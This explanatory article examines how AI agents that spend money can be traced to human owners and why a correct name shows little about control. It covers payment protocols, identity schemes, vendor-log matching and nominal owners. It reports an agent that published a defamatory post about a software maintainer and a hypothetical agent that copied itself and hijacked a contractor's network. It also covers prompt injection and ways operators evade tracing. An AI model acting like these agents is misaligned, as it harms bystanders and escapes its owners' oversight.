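# Tracing an AI agent to a human owner, and whether that owner controls it

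## What is the difference between tracing an agent and controlling it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or payments. Agents order groceries, trade cryptocurrency and pay for online services using somebody's money. When an agent causes harm or spends money nobody meant it to spend, the people who lost out want to know who is behind it. They can often find out by tracing the payment to an account with a name on it. But even when the name is correct, they learn very little from it about whether that person had any real control over what the agent did.

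### How an agent comes to hold money

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent pursues goals by acting, without asking permission at each step (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses a stricter test. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and handle vague instructions. As a rough measure of whether it could break a goal into steps, it had to make at least three tool calls on its own. A tool call is a request the model sends to another program, for instance to search a shop or submit an order.

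Somebody has to give the agent access to money, most familiarly by linking a card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets an agent pay without seeing the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

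With a funded account, by contrast, the owner puts in a sum and the agent spends it without asking for further approval. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes a product of this kind from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The owner can cap how much the agent spends per session and per transaction. In one example, an agent finds a better return on an investment at three in the morning and moves the money at once.

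Coinbase's product is also a crypto wallet, so a private key controls the funds. The key is a secret number, and whoever can sign with it can spend. Coinbase keeps the key in its own secure systems, away from the agent. Circle, which also offers wallets for agents, splits the key into two shares, never exposes them to the agent, and cannot move the funds without the owner's authorisation. A developer who doesn't use such services can give the agent the key, but then no outside limit protects the balance. These tools are no longer only for programmers. In July, Roberts (2026) reported in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* on a wallet for non-technical users of Claude and ChatGPT.

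### Who may stand behind it

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. "Owner" here means the principal who funds or runs the agent. The company that built and deployed the product and the developer of the underlying model may also have shaped what the agent does. For example, a shopper may use a supermarket's agent that runs on another firm's model.

*Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, summarises a workshop whose participants wanted responsibility spread across builders, integrators, platforms and end-users, because each influences an agent's behaviour. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze, for example, to assemble their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that the business cannot inspect the underlying model, and that the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which its customers will use the agent.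 Yet tracing a payment from such an agent may lead only to the business.

### Tracing has two links

Traceability means that an action can be reliably linked to the agent that took it, and that agent to a definite legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that a court can call to account. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes this division into two links. The paper describes China's national identity system for agents, and some of its authors work for bodies that run the system. In that system, the agent signs its actions with its own key, which provides the first link. To establish the second, a legal authority must combine records from two government agencies, one holding the verified identity and the other holding the connection to the agent.

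He and colleagues make a strong case for tracing. A victim can see everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. Safeguards that block harmful actions in advance will miss some, and someone must be able to find a defendant for the harms that get through. But He and colleagues concede that the path may end at a person who is "definite", meaning real and verified, but not "responsible".

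An agent can be traceable to its owner without being under the owner's control, and the reverse is also possible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which calls the tie between an AI's actions and a human its "thin" identity, describes a hypothetical case set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the internet connection, and declines to read the technical details. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The investigators have found the right house, but nobody can establish which agent authorised the routing, and some of the candidates no longer exist. The householder is at best vaguely aware of what happened.

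### Control consists of four powers

Control, unlike traceability, is the power to direct an agent, understand what it is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and stop it in time. An owner can have some of these powers without the others.

Suppose Ines sets up an agent to buy food and cleaning supplies for her home. She links her card and lets it spend up to €400 a month. Every order goes through her account, which is in her real name.

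- **Directing.** Ines tells the agent to buy from small local shops. The company behind the app has fixed it to rank sellers by price, so her instruction changes nothing about what arrives.
- **Understanding.** She believes the agent replaces whatever has run out. In fact it predicts what will run out from past orders, and since the fortnight when her sister's family came to stay it has been shopping for seven.
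- **Noticing.** The agent splits the shopping into dozens of orders of six or seven euros. Her bank sends alerts only above fifty, and the monthly total stays within the budget.
- **Stopping.** When she does see the problem she presses pause. The app starts no new tasks, but the agent has already taken out three subscriptions in her name, and the sellers go on delivering and charging.

Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. A neighbour who fully controlled the same agent could have a bank statement just like hers.

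Research on human oversight supports a similar split. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with enough causal power over it and enough knowledge of the situation. Directing and stopping fall under causal power, and understanding and noticing fall under knowledge. They add two conditions about the person: self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive during a dull job, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. These conditions matter because the four powers are only abilities, and Ines could have all of them without ever opening the app.

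Sterz and colleagues also exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that ran autonomously had none documented. Twelve either offered users no usage monitoring or only notified them when they reached the usage limit. The survey is a year old, and it relied on public documents without testing the products, so a missing entry may sometimes reflect poor documentation. But an owner who has to rely on the documentation is in much the same position as the researchers.

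### Meaningful human control

Philosophers took up this problem with weapons in mind. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which they also meant to apply to self-driving cars and other civilian systems.

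Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which a human acts, which leads them to two necessary conditions.

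The first is **tracking**. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons had been different, the system would have acted differently. Good results alone do not show this. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled its new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, Ines's agent might please her for a year only because she happens to like cheap food. If her son then develops a nut allergy and she enters it in the app, but the same biscuits keep coming, the agent was never tracking her reasons.

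The second condition is **tracing**, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person accountable for those effects. This sense of tracing is different from following a payment. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because they earlier decided to drink and drive.

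The same person must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon's abilities. No one satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well. A shopping agent could leave the same gap. Its developer might know that it misreads ingredient lists but consider purchases the customer's responsibility, while Ines accepts responsibility for her purchases but assumes the agent reads every label correctly.

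Under this theory, the human who satisfies the tracing condition need not be the owner, and the reasons the system tracks may be those of a designer or a legislator. An agent could therefore be under meaningful human control while the person paying for it has almost none. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control in this sense, and is culpable for that reason.

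A payment record contains little of the information needed to check these conditions. It gives a payee, a sum, a time and an account, perhaps with proof that someone authorised the transaction. Tracking depends on what the agent would have bought in other circumstances, but the record lists only what it did buy. Tracing depends on what some human understood beforehand, and Ines's statement would have the same entries whether she studied the app's settings or never looked at them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that their tracing condition is for more than finding someone to blame after an accident. It requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the accident.

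An owner who must approve every purchase can refuse any of them, but someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" without being in control. Even an attentive owner can miss a problem that appears only across many actions. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It has a defensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a late request, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, which she would never have chosen. The agent responded to the near reasons, those that bear on one action, and missed the distant ones, such as her commitment to teaching. Checking every message would have defeated the purpose of having the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that before the agent starts, she set out purposes, limits and conditions for handing a decision back to her,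 and that she then inspect the pattern of its actions and revise her instructions.

Tracking also has a weakness, which Baum and colleagues take from the philosopher Veluwenkamp. Some reasons apply to everyone, such as the reason not to sell a child a dangerous toy. An agent that respects such a reason isn't tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking alone cannot determine who should answer for the agent. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons should be those attached to the principal's role, such as supervisor or employee. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. Ordinary traceability is useful here because it at least provides a name.

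An agent can have a traceable owner without control, and a controlling owner whom nobody can trace. All four cases below are invented.

| | The owner controls the agent | The owner does not control the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceable to the owner** | A man's agent fills a grocery basket every week. He knows how it chooses, takes out what he does not want, pays with his own card and can switch the agent off with one tap. | A baker's agent restocks her shop from an account in her name. It starts buying flour at double the usual price. She learns of it from the quarterly accounts and cannot find the setting that would stop it. |
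| **Not traceable to the owner** | A ticket tout runs twenty agents from crypto wallets that nobody can connect to him. He sets their targets each morning, watches the orders come in and halts them when a site grows suspicious. | A student leaves a trading agent on a rented server, with a crypto wallet and its key, under a false name. She loses the login. The agent goes on trading and paying for the server. |

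## What does a payment trail prove about who is behind an agent?

Companies that want agents to shop are building systems that record much more than a card statement does, including the limits the owner approved and the key the agent signed with. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since handed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a separate mode for purchases the agent makes while the user is away.

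### One purchase while the owner is away

Suppose Ines needs walking boots and won't wear leather. On Monday she asks her agent to buy a particular synthetic pair once the price drops below €120. On Thursday, the agent buys a pair of boots while she is at work.

The trail begins at Ines's bank, which checked her passport when she opened the account. According to He and colleagues, remote financial services everywhere have to make such checks, and international rules have eliminated anonymous bank accounts. AP2's *Flow Examples*, which describes a purchase step by step, starts with a user who has already enrolled. The bank's check ties the account to a real person, but if Ines opened it seven years ago, the bank's file contains nothing about the agent.

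On Monday the agent turns Ines's request into a draft mandate, a record of which products it may buy, from which shops, at what maximum price and until when. The draft also contains the agent's public key, so that other software can't use the mandate. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on fixed code with no language model, displays the draft, and Ines approves it with her fingerprint. AP2 calls this an open mandate because no specific basket exists yet.

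The signed approval is the only record in the trail of an action by Ines herself, and the agent wrote the text she approved. Suppose that text listed two acceptable pairs, the synthetic boots and a similar pair in leather, and Ines approved it without scrolling down. Her signature would cover both pairs. It is good evidence that someone who could unlock her phone accepted the list, but it does not prove that she read the list or that the list matched her request.

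Even the signature may not be Ines's, because AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. Ines can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, or the agent's provider can get her consent on its own screen and sign with the provider's key. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, supports both. If the provider signs and Ines later denies approving anything, the signature shows only that the provider's system issued the mandate, and the shop has to trust that the provider asked her.

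On Thursday the leather pair drops to €112. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the contents and the price. The agent uses its private key to sign a closed mandate for exactly that basket, and sends it with the open mandate. This proves that software holding the key Ines approved then approved these boots. It doesn't show why the agent chose them. The model may have made a mistake, or someone may have planted text on a web page that the model took for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The mandate limits the damage, but a hijacked agent's signature is as valid as any other. The key also doesn't identify the agent's maker, because AP2 leaves that to the shopping protocol around it.

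AP2 splits the mandate in two, with one part for the basket and one for the payment. The wallet or bank that holds Ines's card checks the payment part first and releases a payment token, which the agent sends to the shop along with the basket part. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the conditions in the open mandate. To protect Ines's privacy, the agent reveals only the entries relevant to this sale, and the trusted surface may add decoys. The shop can see that leather boots were acceptable, but not what else was on the list. If the shop can't verify one of the conditions, it returns an error, and Ines may be asked to approve the specific basket. Unless she does, nobody has a record of showing her the actual purchase.

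Finally, the shop's payment processor checks the payment part again and signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order. If there is a dispute, an examiner can recompute the hashes (short digital fingerprints that link the mandates and receipts) to check whether anyone has altered a document. According to AP2, the documents can then serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, though Ines saw only Monday's list. The specification leaves open how to resolve the dispute and how long anyone must keep the records.

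These records are far better evidence than a card statement. If the agent had paid €140, Ines could prove that the sale broke her limits. But for the leather boots, the records support the shop's case, even though she never chose them, may not have understood that they were allowed, and did not see the purchase.

### A wallet with no name attached

An agent can also pay over x402, an open protocol that Coinbase launched in 2025. No step of an x402 payment requires a name or a mandate. The agent requests something from a server, such as a data file, and the server replies with the web response code "402 Payment Required", a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a transfer with its wallet's private key and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server, or a service working for it, then checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain.

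When an agent pays in cryptocurrency, the seller gets a wallet address, an amount, a time and an entry in a public ledger. The signature proves that someone or something with the key authorised the payment. If the wallet is self-held, meaning that no company keeps the key on the owner's behalf, there may never have been an identity check. An investigator can trace the money back through the ledger and may reach an exchange that knows its customer. But the fact that this customer once bought the coins is weak evidence about who runs the agent now. Even an investigator who finds the owner can't tell from the payments what the owner wanted, because they include no record of the owner's instructions.

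x402 doesn't rule out better records. Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* describes AP2 as a layer for authorisation that moves no money, and x402 as one of the systems that do. The two can work together: AP2 includes sample code for an agent that pays over x402 while its user is away. With a mandate attached, the seller would have evidence of someone's approval, though still only of the limits.

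### Know-your-agent schemes

Banks call their identity checks "know your customer", and identity companies now sell "know your agent" checks. Trulioo, one of these companies, set out the idea in a white paper with PayOS, centred on a Digital Agent Passport. PYMNTS's *Identity Platform Trulioo Joins Google's Agent Payments Protocol* describes the passport as a tamper-proof credential showing who built the agent, whom it represents and what permissions it has. According to He and colleagues, companies that manage agents for businesses also register every agent and tie it to a verified human or organisational sponsor.

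A passport would fill one of the gaps in the boots case by showing the shop who made the agent. It would also correctly name Ines. But it describes a standing relationship, so it would be the same on Thursday as on Monday, whatever the agent had bought in between. PayPal, which supports AP2, ties accountability to the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not to the agent. Under such a rule, a passport mainly helps others find one of those parties.

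The people designing these schemes have mostly asked other questions. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lists three: which agent performed an action, whether it was authorised, and whether others can verify the evidence. An agent could satisfy all three even if its owner had no idea what it was doing.

### China's split records

Most of these schemes reveal the owner's identity to a business. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe hides it from every business and divides knowledge of it between two government agencies.

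A person first verifies their identity, including a facial check, with a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry keeps the name. It sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The number is specific to that person's dealings with the Center, so no other organisation can use it to look them up. The Center then links the number to the public key of each agent the person registers. The ministry can connect the number to a name but knows nothing of the agents, and the Center can connect it to agents but has no name. (Companies prove their identity through a separate business register.)

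When a registered agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a new credential that shows a verified person or company is behind it but does not reveal which one. The service keeps a copy. To trace the agent, a legal authority must compel the Center to disclose the reference number, and then separately compel the ministry to match that number to a name. No one other than that authority ever has both the Center's and the ministry's information.

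The protection is institutional rather than mathematical, so a state that can compel both agencies could get around it, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs, and nobody notifies the person traced. A fraud victim can learn the owner's identity only through the authorities.

He and colleagues defend the design on legal grounds, comparing four foundations for accountability: watching what agents do, building up reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and attributing actions to a legal person. They argue that only attribution carries legal force in cases of fraud, injury or breach of contract. A bad reputation may warn future customers, but it doesn't compensate those already harmed. This is convincing as far as it goes, but a court needs more than a name to decide that the person named should pay.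 The design also weakens the other approaches, because a platform can't ban a person it can't identify, and a bad record doesn't follow the owner to the next agent.

The trail is weaker evidence about the owner than its two-agency design might suggest. The person passes the identity check once and can then link any number of agents through a simple registration for each. He et al. regard that registration as the moment when the person knowingly accepts accountability. But it shows only that the person accepted accountability for the agent as a whole, not that they knew about a later purchase. The person may even be a straw principal, recruited so that tracing ends with them. If the agent creates sub-agents that share its key, investigators can't tell from the signatures which of them acted.

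The system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. There seems to be no public report that it did, and He and colleagues' paper contains no operating data. Several other Chinese schemes did start around that time and are easy to confuse with it:

- In July, officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents under new national guidelines, according to 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report on a Hunan news site.
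- On September 18, a centre in Xiamen began a trial of an agent-identity network, as the state news site Xinhuanet reported in 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).
- In October came news of a platform from Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center, which also assigns agents their addresses in the split-record system. The technology site IT168 described it in IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). It anchors an agent's identity in the internet's domain-name system.

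### Matching an agent to its model vendor's logs

An agent can do harm, such as sending abusive messages, without paying for anything or showing a credential. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) instead look for the owner through the AI model the agent uses. Many agents send each step of their work to a model run by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the vendor logs each call under a customer's account. The victim sees the agent's behaviour and the vendor sees the model calls, but neither can match the two. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position in 2026, when they separately investigated the same intrusion.

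In the proposed protocol, an authorised body such as the police or a platform's abuse team places a mark where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a reply to one of the agent's messages. The investigators note when the agent read it, then send the mark and a narrow time window to the vendors. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and produces a ranked list of matches. The vendor can then warn or suspend the account, or pass the result back for legal action. It doesn't have to show the investigators anyone else's conversations.

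A mark can also be a combination of ordinary features, such as the topic and tone of a message or the layout of a page. The investigators pick several features at random from a long list and work them into the content. The vendor then checks each session with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the features. A session counts as a match if enough of them appear.

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on synthetic conversations, real web pages and a hacking agent that attempted 15 purpose-built challenges. When nobody filtered the agent's input, the search recovered every code the researchers had placed in the conversations and challenges. On web pages, ordinary processing sometimes removed a code before the page reached the model. The table gives the results for combinations of five features when operators did nothing to avoid detection.

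| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most for anyone who might be wrongly accused. If 1,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 15 false matches alongside the real one. For web pages, there would be about 106 false matches. Requiring all five features on web pages cuts the error rate to 2.0%, but the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The error rate for hacking is based on just 150 sessions. A match on these features gives investigators a lead to check, but a unique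 code found word for word in a log is much stronger evidence.

The protocol also covers open models that an outside company hosts. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on infrastructure the operator controls, because no vendor has a log to search.

Where there is a log, it may lead to someone other than the person who paid. In this protocol, the account belongs to whoever built and deployed the agent. For the boots, that would probably be the company behind Ines's app, while the card payment leads to Ines. The log could still help her, because it holds the text sent to the model, which may include her request on Monday for boots that weren't leather. The payment records wouldn't contain that request. However, Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep their logs for only a limited time.

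## How can the named owner be someone who does not run the agent?

A payment trail or a vendor's log can correctly identify a real person who had no part in what the agent did. A nominal principal is someone recorded as an agent's principal who does not direct it. This happens in four ways. A straw is a person whose name conceals whoever runs the agent. An absent owner starts an agent and then stops attending to it. In a dispersed group, many people own a share of the agent and none of them decides what it does. An empty legal shell is a company that owns the agent on paper while no human makes its decisions. An investigator who reaches a straw should keep looking, because someone else is in charge. In the other three cases, there may be nobody else to find.

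### Straws

Suppose Tomas answers an advert offering €300 for twenty minutes' work. He scans his face and identity card, hands over the login and hears nothing more. A stranger then uses his identity to run agents that sell tickets for concerts that don't exist. Every record of those agents is genuine and leads to Tomas.

He and colleagues count this among the threats to China's agent-identity system. They describe an instigator who passes the identity check by paying or coercing a real person, or by stealing someone's identity. The system's cryptography makes it hard to forge a link between an agent and an innocent person, but it doesn't prevent this, because Tomas's link is genuine. A lawful trace would work as designed and lead to someone who isn't responsible and probably couldn't pay damages. He and colleagues expect this because every system that required real names has produced a black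 market in verified accounts. Getting from the straw owner to the instigator can take a further investigation outside the system.

Because the system checks a person's identity only once, one straw can also be the named owner of many agents. If the stranger registers 200 agents under Tomas's name, the €300 works out at €1.50 per agent. A stranger with Tomas's login may be able to complete every registration without him, so the registrations wouldn't prove that Tomas agreed to any of the agents.

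The State Information Center might be able to help expose straw owners, because it uses the same reference number for all of a person's agents and could notice that one person has 200 of them. He and colleagues discuss this only as a privacy risk. Government agencies can also ask the Center to block a person's reference number, but it isn't settled whether a block would cut off existing agents or only prevent new ones.

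### What a borrowed identity costs

The best measurements of the trade in verified accounts concern phone numbers. Most online platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards will receive that code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks these fees daily on more than 500 platforms. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers found seventeen vendors and built the index from a few of the ten with the most web traffic. A script collects each vendor's prices and stock, and prices with more verifications for sale count more in the average.

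In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. If they are right, such rules make fake accounts more expensive, but a verification still costs less than five dollars even in Japan.

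The researchers also tested the service by trying to verify fake US Facebook accounts. One large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, so a buyer using the worse vendor would need about five attempts for each working account. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers, but numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

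A phone check shows only that someone can receive a text message, whereas a bank checks documents and often a face. The evidence on accounts that have passed those stricter checks is much thinner. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* lists older asking prices, apparently from 2023, of $410 for a verified account at the crypto exchange Binance, $1,170 at its competitor Kraken and $2,650 at the German bank N26. Some of the accounts may not have worked or even existed. More recently, CFOtech Asia reported on research by AMLTRIX, which studies money laundering, that found verified accounts priced well above raw identity data. The person whose identity is on the account often finds out only when a debt collector or the police get in touch.

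A serious identity check probably makes straw owners more expensive, but the price matters less to an instigator who can spread it over hundreds of agents.

### The absent owner

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the account responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. The account belonged to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, and the agent later posted an apology. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February and lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

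Within days, someone came forward anonymously as the operator. Shambaugh quoted their account at length and assessed it in a post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The operator says the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to set its own reminders for almost everything. The operator also told it to keep a blog, to read about its work there instead of getting messages. When the agent did report a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints came in, the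 operator told the agent to "act more professional", but has not explained why it was left running for six days after the attack.

They also switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent did. This would scatter the evidence that Chocron and colleagues hope to find in vendors' logs.

The agent's personality came from a plain-English file that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it. The operator says they don't know when the line about not standing down appeared or changed. If that is true, the owner could not tell which of the agent's instructions they had written.

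Nobody has verified any of this. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the operator's denials as claims. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He points out that the proposal, the attack and the apology fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could by hand. The posts read like AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct style.

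This evidence is good for ruling out a human author but weaker for ruling out a human who ordered the attack. One short message telling the agent to attack Shambaugh would have produced the same speed and prose. The evidence against an order is limited to the operator's word, the agent's comments that it was corrected only afterwards, and the fact that it apologised and attacked nobody else. Shambaugh notes that the only activity logs available are the public ones on GitHub, that the operator could have sent messages throughout, and that the operator may have invented the personality file.

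If the operator is telling the truth, they still had most of the means of control. They could read the blog, the agent sent them messages, and they could have shut down the virtual machine at any time. Unlike a baker who can't find the setting that would stop her agent, the operator had a way to stop theirs and didn't use it. An identity check on the GitHub account would have correctly named the operator, but it would not have shown whether anyone was paying attention to the agent.

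The named owner may also have died. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. If the agent paid with the owner's bank card, the bank would probably cancel the card once it learned of the death, but a crypto wallet whose key the agent holds would keep working.

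### Groups in which nobody decides

Suppose 4,000 people buy tokens in an investment fund run by an agent. Holders can vote to change the agent's instructions or switch it off, but a vote is valid only if at least a fifth of the tokens take part. In the last three votes, about 3% did. An investigator might be able to identify all 4,000 holders, but none of them can direct or stop the agent alone, and each may assume that others are watching it. Whether they are liable for the harm it does is a separate legal question.

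Such a group has formal control. Bayern (2019), a law professor writing on an Oxford law blog, gives the extreme example of a company whose thousands of members may act only unanimously, if at all. If even one member died or lost a password, the members could no longer make any decisions.

Leibo and colleagues raise a related problem with open-source software. If developers all over the world contributed to an agent's code, it may be practically impossible to find one responsible party. This is less of an obstacle when somebody has set up a particular copy of the agent. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, and the person to look for was the one who installed it, gave it accounts and told it what to do. The contributors to OpenClaw didn't own that copy and couldn't have switched it off.

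Before concluding that nobody is in charge, an investigator should also find out who holds the tokens and who can change the code. If three of the 4,000 holders own 60% of the tokens, those three can decide every vote. A developer who kept an administrator password that overrides the votes has more control than all the holders together. In either case, the long list of owners hides who controls the agent, much as a straw owner would.

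### Companies without human members

A shell company is a legal person with little or no business of its own. It can hold a bank account, own property and sue. Most shell companies are lawful, and there is normally a human behind one, even if that human is well hidden. But Bayern argues that American law allows a company to have no human behind it.

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposes a way for software to control a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners are called "members", and its internal rules are in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software determines, and then resigns. The company now has no members but can still own property and make contracts. Bayern proposed this structure for software that could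 already do business on its own account because Bitcoin let it avoid the ordinary financial system. He stresses in a later book chapter, *In the Company of Robots* (2021), that the software doesn't need to be intelligent. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, describes a version in which the company also owns the software that runs it. Anyone tracing that software's payments would arrive at the company, whose own rules would lead back to the software.

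The technique depends on the wording of each state's statute, and Häusermann describes Bayern's claim as covering only certain US states. Critics have objected that courts would find some way to block such a company, perhaps because it is too far from anything the law has dealt with before. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects that objection. On the Oxford blog, he asks how a company with no members differs from one whose thousands of members can never agree. The comparison shows that the law already tolerates companies nobody can control, but a judge could treat a company that became deadlocked differently from one whose founder designed it to have nobody in charge.

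Bayern also argues that one permissive state is enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally decide questions about how a company is organised under the law of the place where it was formed, so a company formed in one state could operate in others. However, an earlier post on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) left open how far other countries would tolerate new uses of existing company forms.

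Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepts that the technique works and considers it a serious danger. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argues that companies with no human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A company would also give software an identity, so it could trade and build up wealth without anyone realising it was software. LoPucki doubts that governments could stop this, because states compete to attract company registrations, a company can move to a more lenient state, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.

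An instigator who only wants to hide can buy an ordinary shell company instead of using Bayern's legal method. The claim about crime is a forecast, but researchers have tested the claim that nobody checks who is behind a company.

### Rules that look past the name

Governments fighting money laundering have dealt with nominal owners for decades. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standard, expects countries to have accurate information on the "beneficial ownership and control" of companies. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or account, even if the paperwork names someone else. If a cleaner owns all the shares in a company but follows the instructions of a businessman who pays her, the businessman is the beneficial owner.

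In practice, the authorities depend on somebody having asked for that information. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that sell shell companies ask for it. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. In every email they requested a company and stressed confidentiality, and in nearly all versions they also asked what identity documents the provider would need. They assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. They counted a reply as compliant only if the provider asked for a certified copy of government photo identification.

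Of the providers that replied, 48% fell short of that standard and 22% asked for no identity document. The table shows results for six versions of the email sent to the international sample, as percentages of all emails, including unanswered ones.

| Email | Asked for certified ID | Offered a company with no ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer from a low-risk country | 18.9% | 8.7% | 44.9% |
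| Mentioned the FATF rule | 16.9% | 9.0% | 48.6% |
| Mentioned the rule and penalties | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offered extra money for confidentiality | 14.2% | 6.0% | 49.9% |
| Suggested corruption | 15.2% | 8.9% | 53.6% |
| Suggested terrorist financing | 15.3% | 5.4% | 58.1% |

Reminding providers of the rule did not make them more likely to follow it. Offering extra money reduced requests for certified documents, but it also reduced offers that required no documents. Many providers never replied, and most of these also ignored a harmless follow-up enquiry from the researchers, which suggests that their silence was not caution.

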